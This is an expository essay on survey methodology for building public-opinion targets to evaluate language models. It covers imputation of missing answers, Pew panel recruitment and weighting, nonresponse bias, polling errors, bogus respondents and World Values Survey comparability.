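A researcher can impute missing answers, filling each gap with a plausible answer, instead of removing or keeping them. Statisticians usually use multiple imputation, which fills the gaps several times with different random draws so that the variation between the completed datasets shows how uncertain the filled-in answers are.

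How well a method handles missing answers depends on why they are missing. When Pew asks a question of a random half of its respondents, the other half's answers are missing completely at random. When the chance that an answer is missing depends only on things the survey recorded, such as education, statisticians confusingly call the answer "missing at random". When it depends on the unrecorded opinion itself, as when opponents of integration keep quiet, the answer is "missing not at random". Methods that learn only from the recorded answers can then produce wrong results, and nothing in the data reveals the error.

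Language models might help because they bring outside knowledge of what people think. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, with more than 5 million filled-in answers from four public opinion surveys. The main comparison used 140 questions from OpinionQA's data. For each question, they took 500 people who had answered it, hid half of the answers and had each method fill them in. They then estimated how strongly the opinion was related to political ideology, with a 95% confidence interval. A sound method's intervals should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The table shows how often each method's intervals did, with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the language model.

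| Method | Missing completely at random | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, given only the person's traits | 76% | 65% | 78% |
| Language model, also given 100 similar people's answers | 91% | 88% | 88% |
| Standard multiple imputation | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| No imputation, missing people removed | 96% | 91% | 89% |

At its best, the language model's typical error was about the same as that of standard multiple imputation, but its intervals were too narrow. It was also less dependable across topics. Its coverage was lowest in the surveys on race and on gender and leadership, where it fell to 76%, while standard imputation's coverage was at least 86% on all 14 surveys. A run took about 15 minutes on specialized chips, compared with a few seconds for the statistical methods. Holtdirk and colleagues recommend standard multiple imputation as the default.

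Their measure concerns a relationship between two variables, while a target needs the share of people giving each answer. One result on shares favors the language models. When answers were missing not at random, the model given only people's traits came closest to the hidden distribution, because every method that learned from the remaining answers reproduced their skew. Outside knowledge therefore helps with the hardest case, though nobody can tell from a real survey file whether its answers are missing not at random.

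How the model fills in missing answers also matters, because a developer who picks the model that predicts individual answers more accurately can get a worse target. Suppose the 300 people who didn't know about the new law would also split 60 to 40. A model that assigns "support" to all of them is right 60% of the time but raises total support to 72%. A model that draws answers at random in the proportion 60 to 40 is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) but leaves total support at the correct 60%.

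Many people who say "don't know" have no opinion, so even a much better model would be filling in made-up opinions for them. The experiment didn't test this case, because it hid only answers that people had given. Evaluation would also still be partly circular. If a language model supplies 30% of a target, a second model can score well by sharing the first model's assumptions about people, without being any closer to the public's views.

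### A rule for each use

Researchers comparing a model's opinions with those of different groups should remove "don't know" and refusals from both the human answers and the model's, and report how often each side gave them. They should weight groups that answered at different rates back to their original sizes, then repeat the comparison at both ends of the bounds. If the model is closer to Democrats at one end and to Republicans at the other, the question can't show which group it resembles more.

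A model meant to predict survey results should reproduce "don't know" answers too. It should answer under the same conditions as the respondents, with a "not sure" option only if they had one. Separate scores for whether people give an opinion and which side they take show which of the two the model gets wrong.

If 30% of people have no opinion on a question and the rest split 60 to 40, the target for an assistant that describes public opinion should include the 30% as well as the share who chose each answer. The assistant can then tell users how many people had no view. A developer who wants to train an assistant's own default answers on survey data should leave out questions on which a large share of people had no opinion. Removing only the people without an opinion would teach the model a 60 to 40 split that excludes 30% of the public.

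Imputed answers belong in estimates of what the whole public would say if everyone took a side. Researchers making these estimates should publish the bounds first, then the result under several stated assumptions about the people whose answers are missing. They can use a language model to suggest some of those assumptions, but they shouldn't include its guesses in a target used to grade or train other models.

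## Who answered: panel recruitment, nonresponse and weights

Researchers know something about people who skip one question, because those people usually answer others, but most of the people a survey tries to reach never answer anything. In June 2026, Pew Research Center invited 4,069 members of the American Trends Panel (ATP) to take wave 195, and 3,488 did, a response rate of 86%. The rate is 3% when counted from the letters Pew sends to recruit the panel.

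### From a letter to an answer

Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* describes how the panel is recruited. Since 2018, Pew has drawn a random sample of home addresses from a Postal Service list that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It mails each household a letter and a small reward in advance, and selects the adult with the next birthday so that the household can't choose its most willing member. Nobody can volunteer for the panel. Before 2018, Pew recruited by calling random telephone numbers, so everyone who answered the three OpinionQA waves from 2017 was recruited by telephone.

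Here is what happens to 1,000 people selected in this way, at the rates Pew gives for wave 195:

| Stage | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the recruitment survey | 12% | 120 |
| Agree to join the panel | 74% | 89 |
| Are still active in June 2026 | 40% | 36 |
| Answer wave 195 | 86% | 31 |

Multiplying the four rates gives 0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.86 = 0.031, the 3% that Pew reports. The largest loss is at the start, when 88% don't answer the recruitment survey. The next largest is attrition, the gradual loss of people who had joined. Pew has recruited roughly once a year since 2014, partly to replace them.

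Pew works hard to limit nonresponse. It paid everyone who took wave 195 between $5 and $20, with more for people from hard-to-reach groups. Web respondents got up to two email and two text reminders, and people who prefer the telephone, 126 of the 3,488, got up to six calls. Even so, 413 panel members never logged on or answered the phone, and another 166 did but didn't finish the survey.

### Answering surveys for years

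The people who stay in a panel may also change because they are in it, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. Someone asked to rate the speaker of the House every few months might start reading about Congress, and would then no longer resemble the people outside the panel. By October 2020, members Pew had recruited in 2014 had taken an average of 58 surveys.

Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* reports an experiment on whether taking surveys changes how panelists answer later ones. In November 2019 all panelists took a survey about news. Pew then invited 10,855 of them to six more surveys about news and asked the other 1,000, chosen at random, nothing more on the subject until August 2020. That month, both groups and a group of new recruits answered some of the original questions.

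Of the people given few surveys about politics, 57% said they followed government and current affairs "most of the time", compared with 50% of those given many. The difference would have gone the other way if the surveys had made people more interested in politics. Pew suggests that people exaggerate such habits at first and become more honest as they get used to the panel. That is plausible, but Pew had decided beforehand to read increases as harm and decreases as probable improvement, and it admits that tired respondents hurrying through the survey could produce the same drop.

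Pew separately compared people who joined in different years and found one real change in behavior. New recruits had lower voter registration rates at every date Pew checked. In October 2018, 76% of that year's recruits were registered to vote, compared with 82% of those from 2014.

Pew chose the measures it thought most likely to change, so the small effects are reassuring. But those measures were all about habits, party identification and voter registration, not opinions on policy. Zaller and Feldman argue that many people form such opinions only when asked. If so, long-serving panelists could have more settled views than the public without following the news any more closely, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

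### How Pew makes the weights

The 31 people who remain from the original 1,000 aren't a random sample, and weights are supposed to correct for that. Pew computes the weights in several steps.

Each panelist starts with a base weight that reflects their chance of being recruited, so someone with half the usual chance gets twice the usual weight. Pew then calibrates these weights, adjusting them until the panel matches the population on a list of known characteristics. If Pew invites only some of the panel to a survey wave, it adjusts the weights to allow for that. For Wave 195, for example, it invited every Asian American panelist to get more precise results for a small group, so each of them has to count for less in the national figures. Finally, Pew calibrates the weights again for the people who took the survey and trims the most extreme values.

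The Census Bureau's American Community Survey supplies the population figures for age, gender, education, race, region and how long people have lived in the United States. Another government survey supplies the share of people who volunteer, which matters because volunteers may also be more willing to answer surveys. No official count exists for religion, party or internet use, so Pew takes those figures from its own National Public Opinion Reference Survey. That survey also has nonresponse, and any error this causes carries over into the weights. Pew also weights on turnout and vote choice in 2024, counting panelists as voters only if a national voter registry confirms that they voted.

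A common way to calibrate is raking, which adjusts the sample to match the population on one characteristic at a time and repeats this until all of them match. Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey, of whom 600 have a degree and 300 are under 50. In the population, 400 of every 1,000 adults have a degree and 500 are under 50.

| | Graduates under 50 | Graduates 50 and over | Others under 50 | Others 50 and over |
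|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 200 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| After fitting education | 133 | 267 | 150 | 450 |
| After fitting age | 235 | 186 | 265 | 314 |
| After many rounds | 224 | 176 | 276 | 324 |
| Final weight | 1.12 | 0.44 | 2.76 | 1.08 |

The first step multiplies the number of graduates by 400/600 and the number of non-graduates by 600/400. Education now matches its target, but only 283 of the weighted people are under 50. The second step multiplies the number of people under 50 by 500/283 and the number of older people by 500/717, which corrects age but leaves 421 graduates instead of 400. The errors shrink with every round, and the counts settle at those in the fourth row. Dividing each count by the number of people in that group in the sample gives the group's weight.

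Raking makes the totals for education and for age correct, but not necessarily the combinations. The population might have 180 young graduates per 1,000 people rather than the 224 in the weighted sample, even though both totals match. Pew therefore also calibrates to combinations such as education by age and party by race.

Whether weighting changes a target depends on the opinion being measured. With the rates of support from the "don't know" example, 70% among graduates and 40% among everyone else, the weights lower the result from 58% to 52%. If support is instead 80% among young graduates, 60% among older graduates and young nongraduates, and 40% among older nongraduates, the result is 58% with or without the weights, because having too many graduates raised the unweighted result as much as having too few young people lowered it.

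### The price in precision

In the raking example, each of the 100 young people without a degree counts about six times as much as an older graduate. If a few of those 100 happen to have unusual views, the result moves noticeably. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of people in a simple random sample that would give equally precise results. A standard approximation is

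$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which gives about 695 for the 1,000 people in the example. Trimming limits the loss. Pew cuts off weights below the 1st and above the 99th percentile, accepting a slightly worse match to the population in exchange for more stable results.

For wave 195 the effective size follows from the margin of error, which Pew gives as 1.8 percentage points for the whole sample. The margin for a simple random sample, when opinion is evenly split, is 1.96 × 0.5 divided by the square root of the sample size. Turning this around gives

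$$n_{\text{eff}} = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5}{0.018}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}960$$

The 3,488 respondents therefore give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 3,000. Pew rounds the margin of error, so this effective sample size could be anywhere from about 2,800 to 3,100. The loss was larger in the AI survey of February 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives a margin of 1.6 points for 5,119 respondents, which implies an effective size of about 3,750. Anyone calculating the precision of a target should start from the effective size, because the number of respondents overstates the precision.

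The 1.8-point margin of error covers only chance variation from random sampling. It would be the same if the people who agreed to join the panel had very different views from those who ignored the invitation letter.

### What weights can't repair

If the public is evenly split on a policy, and 3.3% of supporters and 2.7% of opponents answer a survey, the overall response rate is 3%, as in wave 195. Out of 100,000 people on each side, 3,300 supporters and 2,700 opponents answer, so the survey finds 55% in favor. Surveying more people at the same response rates doesn't reduce this 5-point error.

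Weighting on party might correct the estimate. Suppose the public is half Democrats and half Republicans, and 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans favor the policy. One possibility is that 3.5% of Democrats and 2.5% of Republicans answer the survey, regardless of what they think of the policy. This produces the response rates of 3.3% among supporters and 2.7% among opponents. Weighting the parties to equal size then gives the correct estimate of 50% in favor.

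The other possibility is that supporters in both parties answer at 3.3% and opponents in both parties at 2.7%. Among those who respond, 83% of Democrats are then in favor instead of 80%, and 23% of Republicans instead of 20%. Weighting on party gives 53%, so most of the error remains. A researcher can't tell from the data file which of the two happened, because it contains only people who answered.

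The general rule is a short formula. Let $r_i$ be the probability that person *i* answers the survey, let $\bar r$ be its average, and let $y_i$ be 1 for a supporter and 0 for an opponent. The expected error in the share of supporters is then, to a close approximation,

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, y)}{\bar r}$$

The covariance measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together. In the example it is 0.0015, and dividing by 0.03 gives 0.05, the survey's five-point error. If the covariance is zero, so is the bias, even when only 3% respond. If the two response rates were ten times higher, at 33% and 27%, the survey would still find 55%. The difference between the groups' response rates causes the error, though a low overall rate leaves more room for such a difference to arise.

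Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrites this as an exact identity for the people who did answer:

$$\bar y_{\text{sample}} - \bar y_{\text{population}} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here *f* is the share of the whole population in the sample, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the opinion (0.5 if the public is evenly split), and $\rho$ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and holding the opinion. If Pew had invited everybody in the example, *f* would be 0.03, the square root would be 5.7, and a correlation of less than 0.018 would be enough to produce the five-point error.

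Meng gives a more extreme example from a large survey before the 2016 election, in which the correlation between taking part and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, a survey of 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be off by about 2.5 percentage points, making it no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400. Yet the usual formula would give it a margin of error of 0.06 points. Meng uses the term "big data paradox" for the way more data can make people surer of a wrong answer.

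The identity assumes that people's recorded answers are right, so it leaves out the effects of question wording and format on those answers. Researchers also can't use it to work out how wrong a particular survey is, because they can't compute $\rho$ from the sample alone. They need a known result to compare with, which exists for elections but not for most opinions.

### Elections as a test

The table shows the average error in US pre-election polls, measured as the difference between the Democratic lead in the polls and in the result. The figures up to 2024 come from *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) by AAPOR, the professional association of American pollsters. The November 2026 figure comes from Morris (2026), *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, which uses a somewhat different method.

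| Election | Average error in the margin |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.1 points too favorable to Democrats |
| 2018 | 0.1 points too favorable to Democrats |
| 2020 | 4.6 points too favorable to Democrats |
| 2022 | 0.6 points too favorable to Republicans |
| 2024 | 2.7 points too favorable to Democrats |
| 2026 | 3.5 points too favorable to Republicans |

An error in the margin between two candidates is about twice the error in each candidate's share, so even the 2020 polls were off by only about two points per candidate. National presidential polls that year still had their largest error in 40 years.

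In *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, an earlier AAPOR group (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2022) looked for the cause of the polling error. They found that late deciders hadn't favored Trump and that nearly all the polls they could check had been weighted by education. Trump supporters probably hadn't lied to interviewers, since online polls were wrong by about as much and errors were larger in races where Trump wasn't on the ballot. Pollsters also hadn't misjudged whose supporters would vote. That left nonresponse, which the group says caused at least some of the error.

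Clinton and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, reweighting polls to reasonable targets for party and for the 2016 vote, but the error remained. One explanation is the second possibility in the example above, that the Republicans who answered polls liked Trump less than those who didn't answer. Trump had called polls fake, which may have especially discouraged his most loyal supporters from answering. But the group couldn't confirm this, because nobody knows how the people who didn't respond voted, and errors in the weighting targets or in the number of new voters could have had the same effect.

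A small difference in response rates can skew a survey. If 3.12% of one side responds and 2.88% of the other, an even split looks like 52% to 48%, which is roughly the size of the 2020 polling error.

Pollsters did better in 2024, when many of them weighted on people's past votes. AAPOR found that this can help a lot if pollsters know how people voted and who will turn out, but that the results varied from poll to poll. It also found that polls with similar overall results differed widely on how particular groups would vote, especially Hispanic Americans, whose support for Kamala Harris they overstated. Weighting on past votes can correct the national total while leaving the estimates for groups wrong. These group errors matter more for language models than the national error does, because datasets such as OpinionQA and SubPOP consist mostly of targets for groups.

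In 2026 the error went the other way. Polls had Democrats about 9 points ahead for the House of Representatives, and they are on track to win by about 14. The polls underestimated Democrats even though, according to *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026), Democratic supporters were more likely than Republican supporters to take the surveys.

Morris argues that pollsters reached the right people but misjudged which of them would vote. The main evidence is Morris's own poll, which was weighted so that all adults matched the 2024 result. Respondents who said they would definitely vote had favored Harris over Trump by 5.2 points in 2024, close to the margin of about 5 points among people who did vote. In September and October, these respondents favored Democrats by 15.2 points, also close to the actual result. Morris concedes that this test would miss a shortage of former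 Trump voters who had switched sides, although the poll found slightly more of them than a large survey of actual voters did.

If Morris is right, the 2026 miss has little bearing on targets for language models, because a survey of all adults doesn't have to predict who will vote. Such a survey can still have the kind of error that occurred in 2020.

### From votes to opinions

Pew Research Center's *What 2020's Election Poll Errors Tell Us* describes a simulation of how much a polling error like the one in 2020 would distort answers about issues such as immigration or climate change. Pew weighted its 2020 surveys in two ways. One version had the correct lead for Joe Biden among voters, 4.4 points, and equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats among nonvoters. The other had a 12-point lead for Biden and 10 points too many Democrats among nonvoters. Across 48 questions on political issues,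 the percentages differed by less than one point on average and by three points at most. One of the three-point differences was in approval of Trump's performance as president.

The effect is small partly because replacing a few voters changes a lead substantially. Cutting Biden's lead from 12 points to about 4 means replacing 38 Biden voters in every 1,000 people with Trump voters. The added Trump voters also don't all disagree with the Biden voters they replace. Nearly a third of Trump's voters said that immigrants strengthen American society, and 23% of Biden's voters wanted a smaller government.

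For a question with two options, a three-point change in the target moves the alignment score by up to 0.03, and the average change would move it by less than 0.01. If nonresponse caused no error beyond this, most of the comparisons that researchers make would still hold.

But the simulation changes only the number of Trump and Biden voters. As Pew points out, it assumes that Trump voters in the panel think like those outside it, which Clinton and colleagues could not confirm. The three points are therefore an estimate of the error from having the wrong mix of parties. Differences within each party between people who answer and people who don't would add to that error, and could be larger on subjects related to the decision to take a survey, such as trust in institutions or interest in politics.

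Evidence from outside elections is more favorable to panels like Pew's. In 2021 Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to six samples of about 5,000 people each and weighted them all on the same 12 variables. Three samples came from panels recruited by mail, and three were opt-in samples of people who sign up online to take surveys for rewards. On 27 questions with answers known from better sources, the average error was about 2.6 percentage points in the mail-recruited panels and about 5.8 in the opt-in samples.

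An average error of 2.6 points is good for panels in which so few of the people originally selected take part, and it is a strong reason not to dismiss them for their low response rates. But it is indirect evidence about opinions, because the right answers are known only for things that a government agency can count or ask about in a very large survey, and there is no official figure for, say, how many Americans think gun laws are too strict.

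A researcher who builds a target can at least find out how much nonresponse it would take to overturn a result. If a share *p* of the sample supports something, and supporters are *k* times as likely to answer as opponents, the true share is

$$\frac{p}{p + k(1-p)}$$

With *p* = 0.55 and *k* = 3.3/2.7, this gives the 50% in the earlier example. An error as large as the one in 2020 corresponds to a *k* of about 1.08. For a survey result of 60%, the true share would then be 58% if supporters were more likely to respond, and 62% if opponents were. As with the bounds for missing answers, a comparison between groups should hold at both ends of this range.

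### Weights in the benchmarks

Santurkar and colleagues used Pew's weights for OpinionQA, both for the public as a whole and for each of the 60 groups. That is the right choice, but it works better for the public than for the groups, because Pew designs its weights to make the full sample resemble all adults. The weights can give Hindus or Mormons the right share of the total even if those surveyed differ in age or education from other Hindus or Mormons.

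The formula that Durmus and colleagues give for GlobalOpinionQA counts every respondent in a country equally. If their published percentages follow it, each country's target describes the people who were interviewed, and differs from the country's population wherever the sample does. The error may be small in a country where the sample closely resembles the population and large where it has far too many city dwellers or graduates. The dataset is meant for comparing countries, and these uneven errors could make a model seem closer to one public than to another because of who responded to the surveys.

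Wave 195 shows how ignoring the weights can skew results. Of its 3,488 respondents, 1,826 (52%) were Democrats or leaned Democratic and 1,513 (43%) were Republicans or leaned Republican, although Trump had won the 2024 popular vote by 1.5 points. Nonvoters and the extra Asian American respondents may explain part of the difference, but a researcher who used the unweighted counts would have a target considerably more Democratic than the country.

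Using the weights takes one extra column in a calculation, so there is little reason to leave them out when the file has them. Publishing the unweighted target next to the weighted one is also useful, because a large gap between them means the result depends heavily on whether the weights are right.

### Respondents who make it up

Weighting depends on respondents being who they say they are, and in opt-in samples they often aren't. Some people, whom Pew calls bogus respondents, take as many surveys as they can for the rewards, clicking through without reading and claiming to be whoever the pollster is looking for. Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data* reports an early Pew estimate that they made up 4% to 7% of opt-in samples.

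Bogus respondents tend to say yes to everything, so they distort results most on questions to which few people would honestly say yes. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes an opt-in poll, published by *The Economist* and YouGov in December 2023, in which one in five young Americans agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew then put the statement to its own panel, and only 3% of people under 30 agreed, WPXI reports. If 3% is right and bogus respondents always agree, they would have to make up about 18% of the young people in the first poll to produce the 20%. That is far more than the 4% to 7% in opt-in samples overall, but it is consistent with Pew Research Center's finding that bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic. Pew also reports that errors for those two groups in a 2023 study were nearly twice as large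 as for the public as a whole.

If the public is evenly divided on a question, 5% of bogus respondents who all say yes would raise the result only from 50% to 52.5%. An opt-in sample can therefore be an adequate reference for a common opinion nationally but useless for the views of young Hispanic adults. Weighting can make this worse, because if a sample has too few young people, each bogus respondent who claims to be 22 gets a larger weight.

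Bogus respondents are hard to remove from opt-in polls. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three methods on 11,114 opt-in respondents from November 2024: trap questions that catch people who aren't reading, a commercial screening system that people have to pass before the survey starts, and a search for each respondent in a national voter file. Removing suspicious cases generally improved the data, but no single method solved the problem. Searching the voter file increased the error because it removed real people.

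The data in that study are two years old, and trap questions have become less useful since then. Sean Westwood built an AI agent that takes surveys as an invented person and passed 99.8% of attention checks (*The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, 2025). Dimock counts AI-run bot farms among the reasons fake respondents are now harder to remove from opt-in polls (*The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, 2026).

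Pew tries to make cheating on its American Trends Panel unprofitable. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* calculates that someone with five fake accounts, each taking 200 opt-in surveys a day for $1 apiece, could make $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, for an average of $11 each, so using AI to answer them would bring in about $22 a month. Nobody can sign up for the panel, so a cheater would first have to receive one of Pew's letters.

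This is a convincing argument that large-scale fraud is unlikely, but it doesn't cover an ordinary panelist who has a chatbot fill in the answers to save effort. Pew accepts that its respondents could do this. It probably happens more with open-ended questions, since clicking on an option takes less effort than asking a chatbot which one to choose. However, an assistant that can operate a browser removes most of that difference in effort.

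A few answers generated by language models are a minor nuisance for most uses of a survey, but in a target for language models they cause the same circularity as imputed answers. OpinionQA doesn't have this problem, because its last wave dates from July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Opt-in data collected since then may contain a good deal of text and clicks from the systems that researchers want to test, and are best left out of targets.

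## Comparing countries with the World Values Survey

Pew can use one recruitment method and one census for its whole American panel, but the World Values Survey (WVS) relies on a separate team in each country, and the teams work under very different conditions. In New Zealand, researchers draw names from the electoral roll and post a questionnaire. In Egypt, interviewers count houses along a street. A benchmark that ranks countries by how closely a model matches their survey percentages treats every difference between those percentages as a difference of opinion, although some come from how the surveys were conducted.

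### Making a national sample

The World Values Survey (WVS) supplied its Wave 7 master questionnaire of about 290 questions in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish. National teams had to translate it into every language spoken by at least 15% of their population, and the WVS checks translations before fieldwork. Teams also substitute local terms, so a question about confidence in "the churches" can become one about mosques or temples.

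Each team needs a random sample of adults living in private households. The effective sample size should be 1,200, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million people and 1,500 in very large ones such as China and the United States. The preferred method is an interview at home. About 84% of wave 7 interviews were face to face, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), an entry in an international catalogue of household surveys. Another 10% of respondents answered online and 5% by post.

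National surveys can differ greatly, as those in Egypt and New Zealand do. The Egyptian team described its work in the World Values Survey Association's *Survey Methodology Report*, and Perry and Yeung described theirs in *Keeping New Zealand in the World Values Survey, 1985-2019* (2021).

| | Egypt, 2018 | New Zealand, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the sample | 150 places, then houses along a route | Electoral roll |
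| How people answered | To an interviewer at home | Alone, on paper |
| Completed questionnaires | 1,200 | 1,059 |
| Response rate | 72% of households | About 28% of people |
| Core questions left out | 35 | None |

Perry and Yeung ran their survey by post because they couldn't afford interviewers. The World Values Survey Association's description of the New Zealand sample lists 1,200 respondents, but that was only the target. Counting the rows in the data file gives the actual number.

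In Egypt, interviewers chose the first house by adding the digits of the day of the month. On June 22, for example, they were to add 2 and 2, pass four houses and stop at the fifth. A tablet then picked an adult from the household at random. If three visits failed, the supervisor chose another household, which tends to underrepresent people who are often out. A high response rate is also less impressive when households can be replaced. In the Philippines, 730 of the 1,200 interviews took place in replacement households.

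The Egyptian sample had too few young people and too many people who had attended university. People under 30 made up 26% of the sample, compared with 40% in the population figures, which exaggerate the gap because they start at age 15. People who had attended university made up 22.5% of the sample instead of 15.5%. GlobalOpinionQA's published formula applies no weights, so a target built with it would represent a population somewhat older and better educated than Egypt's.

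Some samples also leave out whole regions. The 2018 survey in China didn't cover Tibet or Xinjiang, according to Pew Research Center's *Appendix C* (2023). The areas it covered hold 98% of Chinese adults, so including the two regions would hardly change the national percentages, but the data can't be used to describe Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs live.

Translation is harder to check than coverage. The Philippines has more than 170 languages and dialects. According to Social Weather Stations' technical report for the country, *World Values Survey 7* (2020), the team translated the English questionnaire into Filipino, then translated the Filipino version into six other languages, five of which the 15% rule didn't require. The extra translations let more people answer in their own language, but any mistake in the Filipino version could pass into the other six. The team tested each version on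 five people, which is enough to find a sentence nobody understands but too few to detect a word that makes people ten percentage points more likely to agree.

### Questions that a country doesn't ask

Egypt's team left out the 35 questions because it considered them "sensitive for security reasons or for cultural reasons". The limit in the previous wave was 12, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey 2011*. The missing questions cover confidence in the army, police, courts, government and elections, corruption among officials, government surveillance, military rule, belief in God, and whether homosexuality or sex before marriage is justifiable. IHSN's list of variables for Egypt also lacks a question about having unmarried couples as neighbors, which the team's report doesn't mention.

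China's file has nearly the opposite gaps from Egypt's in its political questions. IHSN lists questions on confidence in the government, the police and the courts, but none on whether officials count votes fairly or rich people buy elections, both of which Egypt's team asked about. Researchers therefore can't use these files to compare the two countries on confidence in the government or the fairness of elections.

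Omitting questions from a country's survey can change which countries a model seems closest to, even when every recorded answer is accurate, because GlobalOpinionQA averages over the questions that each country answered. Suppose a model scores 0.80 with both Egyptians and New Zealanders on 255 shared questions, and 0.60 with New Zealanders on 35 questions that Egypt's survey omitted. Its average is 0.80 for Egypt and 0.78 for New Zealand. The model seems closer to Egyptians only because their survey omitted the 35 questions that lowered New Zealand's average.

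Using only the questions asked in both countries removes this error, but it also removes many subjects on which the two publics might differ most. The result therefore measures agreement only on topics that both survey teams felt able to raise.

### Equal attitudes, different answers

Even with perfect samples and identical questionnaires, two publics with the same attitudes can give different answers. Measurement invariance is the property that a set of questions measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Researchers test for it with factor analysis, which looks for a common attitude behind the answers to several questions. In its simplest form, the model for one question is

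$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

where $\eta$ is the person's attitude, $x$ is the answer and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The loading $\lambda$ says how much the answer changes when the attitude changes by one unit, and the intercept $\tau$ is the expected answer when the attitude is zero.

Invariance has three main levels. Configural invariance means that the same questions group together in every country. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and researchers need it before they compare how strongly an attitude is related to, say, age. Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, and researchers need it to compare averages safely.

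Suppose people in two countries are asked how justifiable divorce is, on a scale from 1 to 10. In both countries, half the people have an attitude of 2 and the other half an attitude of 6.

| | Answer at attitude 2 | Answer at attitude 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A ($\tau$ = 1, $\lambda$ = 1) | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Country B with a higher intercept ($\tau$ = 2.5, $\lambda$ = 1) | 4.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
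| Country B with a lower loading ($\tau$ = 1, $\lambda$ = 0.5) | 2 | 4 | 3 |

A milder translation of "justifiable" could raise the intercept in Country B, making the country seem more tolerant of divorce than it is. A researcher could still compare the gap between the two halves, which is 4 points in both countries. If the loading were lower, that gap would be wrong too.

Benchmarks compare whole distributions of answers, so two countries can score as different even when their averages are equal. Suppose attitudes in two countries follow the same bell curve, but the word for "strongly" is more forceful in country B's language. People in country A choose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" when they are more than 1 standard deviation from the middle, and people in country B only when they are more than 1.5 away. The shares for the four answers are then 16%, 34%, 34% and 16% in country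 A, and 7%, 43%, 43% and 7% in country B. The averages are identical, but the similarity between the two countries is only 0.94 on OpinionQA's measure and 0.81 on GlobalOpinionQA's. A model that matched country A perfectly would therefore seem to misrepresent country B.

### The dispute over the WVS value indices

WVS researchers often combine several questions into an index. Christian Welzel's index of emancipative values, for example, averages 12 questions on subjects such as gender equality, divorce and how much say people should have in government. Egypt's team left out one of the 12, on whether homosexuality is justifiable. In 2016 José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the value indices with factor analysis and concluded that they aren't comparable across all countries. *Measurement Invariance*, a textbook chapter, lists similar results for WVS questions on support for democracy and on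 gender roles.

Welzel and colleagues replied in 2021 that failing these tests proves little, partly because the correlation between two answers depends on how many people give each one. Suppose 20% of a country accepts divorce and 5% accepts abortion, and everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce. The two answers are as closely connected as those percentages allow, but their correlation is only 0.46. In a country where half the people accept both and the other half accept neither, the correlation is 1. The questions may therefore fail the tests because opinion in one country is close to the end of the scale, even if people there understand them the same way as people elsewhere.

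They also argued that the index is formative, meaning that it is defined by its parts, as a cost-of-living index is by its prices, so the parts needn't correlate. Correlation is expected in a reflective index, where the answers are supposed to result from one underlying attitude. Finally, they pointed out that countries' average scores are related to other national characteristics, such as democracy, as theory predicts, which would be unlikely if the scores were meaningless.

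Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) rejected all three arguments in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. Factor models for ordered categories already allow for answers that pile up at one end. Calling an index formative requires a theoretical reason and makes the index harder to check. Distortions in countries' scores also distort the scores' relationship with democracy, so that relationship can't show that the scores are comparable. Sokolov (2021) adds in *Comparability of Formative Measures* that averaging the answers assumes no measurement error, equal importance for every question, and the same scale and reference points in every country.

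Meuleman and colleagues make the stronger statistical argument. But a failed test shows only that countries differ in how they answer, and the difference may be too small to matter. The index can be accurate enough to distinguish Sweden from Egypt but too rough to rank two neighboring countries.

This defense of the indices gives little support to model benchmarks, which mostly compare single questions. An index of 12 questions can still be usable with one bad translation because the other 11 dilute the error, but nothing dilutes it when a question is compared alone. A single question also can't be tested for invariance by itself, because the test needs several related questions. At most, a researcher can test the group that the question belongs to and see whether the question works differently in one country.

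Some single questions are safer to compare across countries than others. "How often do you attend religious services?" can be answered with a frequency, such as once a week, while "How important is God in your life?" leaves people to decide what counts as a 7. These problems matter when someone concludes that a model shares one country's values more than another's. They matter little for predicting survey results, because the model should reproduce the translation effects too.

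### Answers given under fear

Invariance tests can also miss the effect of fear on people's answers. If people overstate their support for the government, the police and the courts by the same amount, their answers remain consistent with each other, and the country just looks more satisfied than it is. The economist Timur Kuran called it preference falsification when people publicly express a preference they don't hold.

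World Values Survey interviewers must explain that the survey is academic, voluntary and confidential. But survey teams are also supposed to give interviewers official letters for local authorities where appropriate, and interviewers may ask for a respondent's name and telephone number so that a supervisor can check their work. A cautious respondent could reasonably doubt that their answers will stay confidential.

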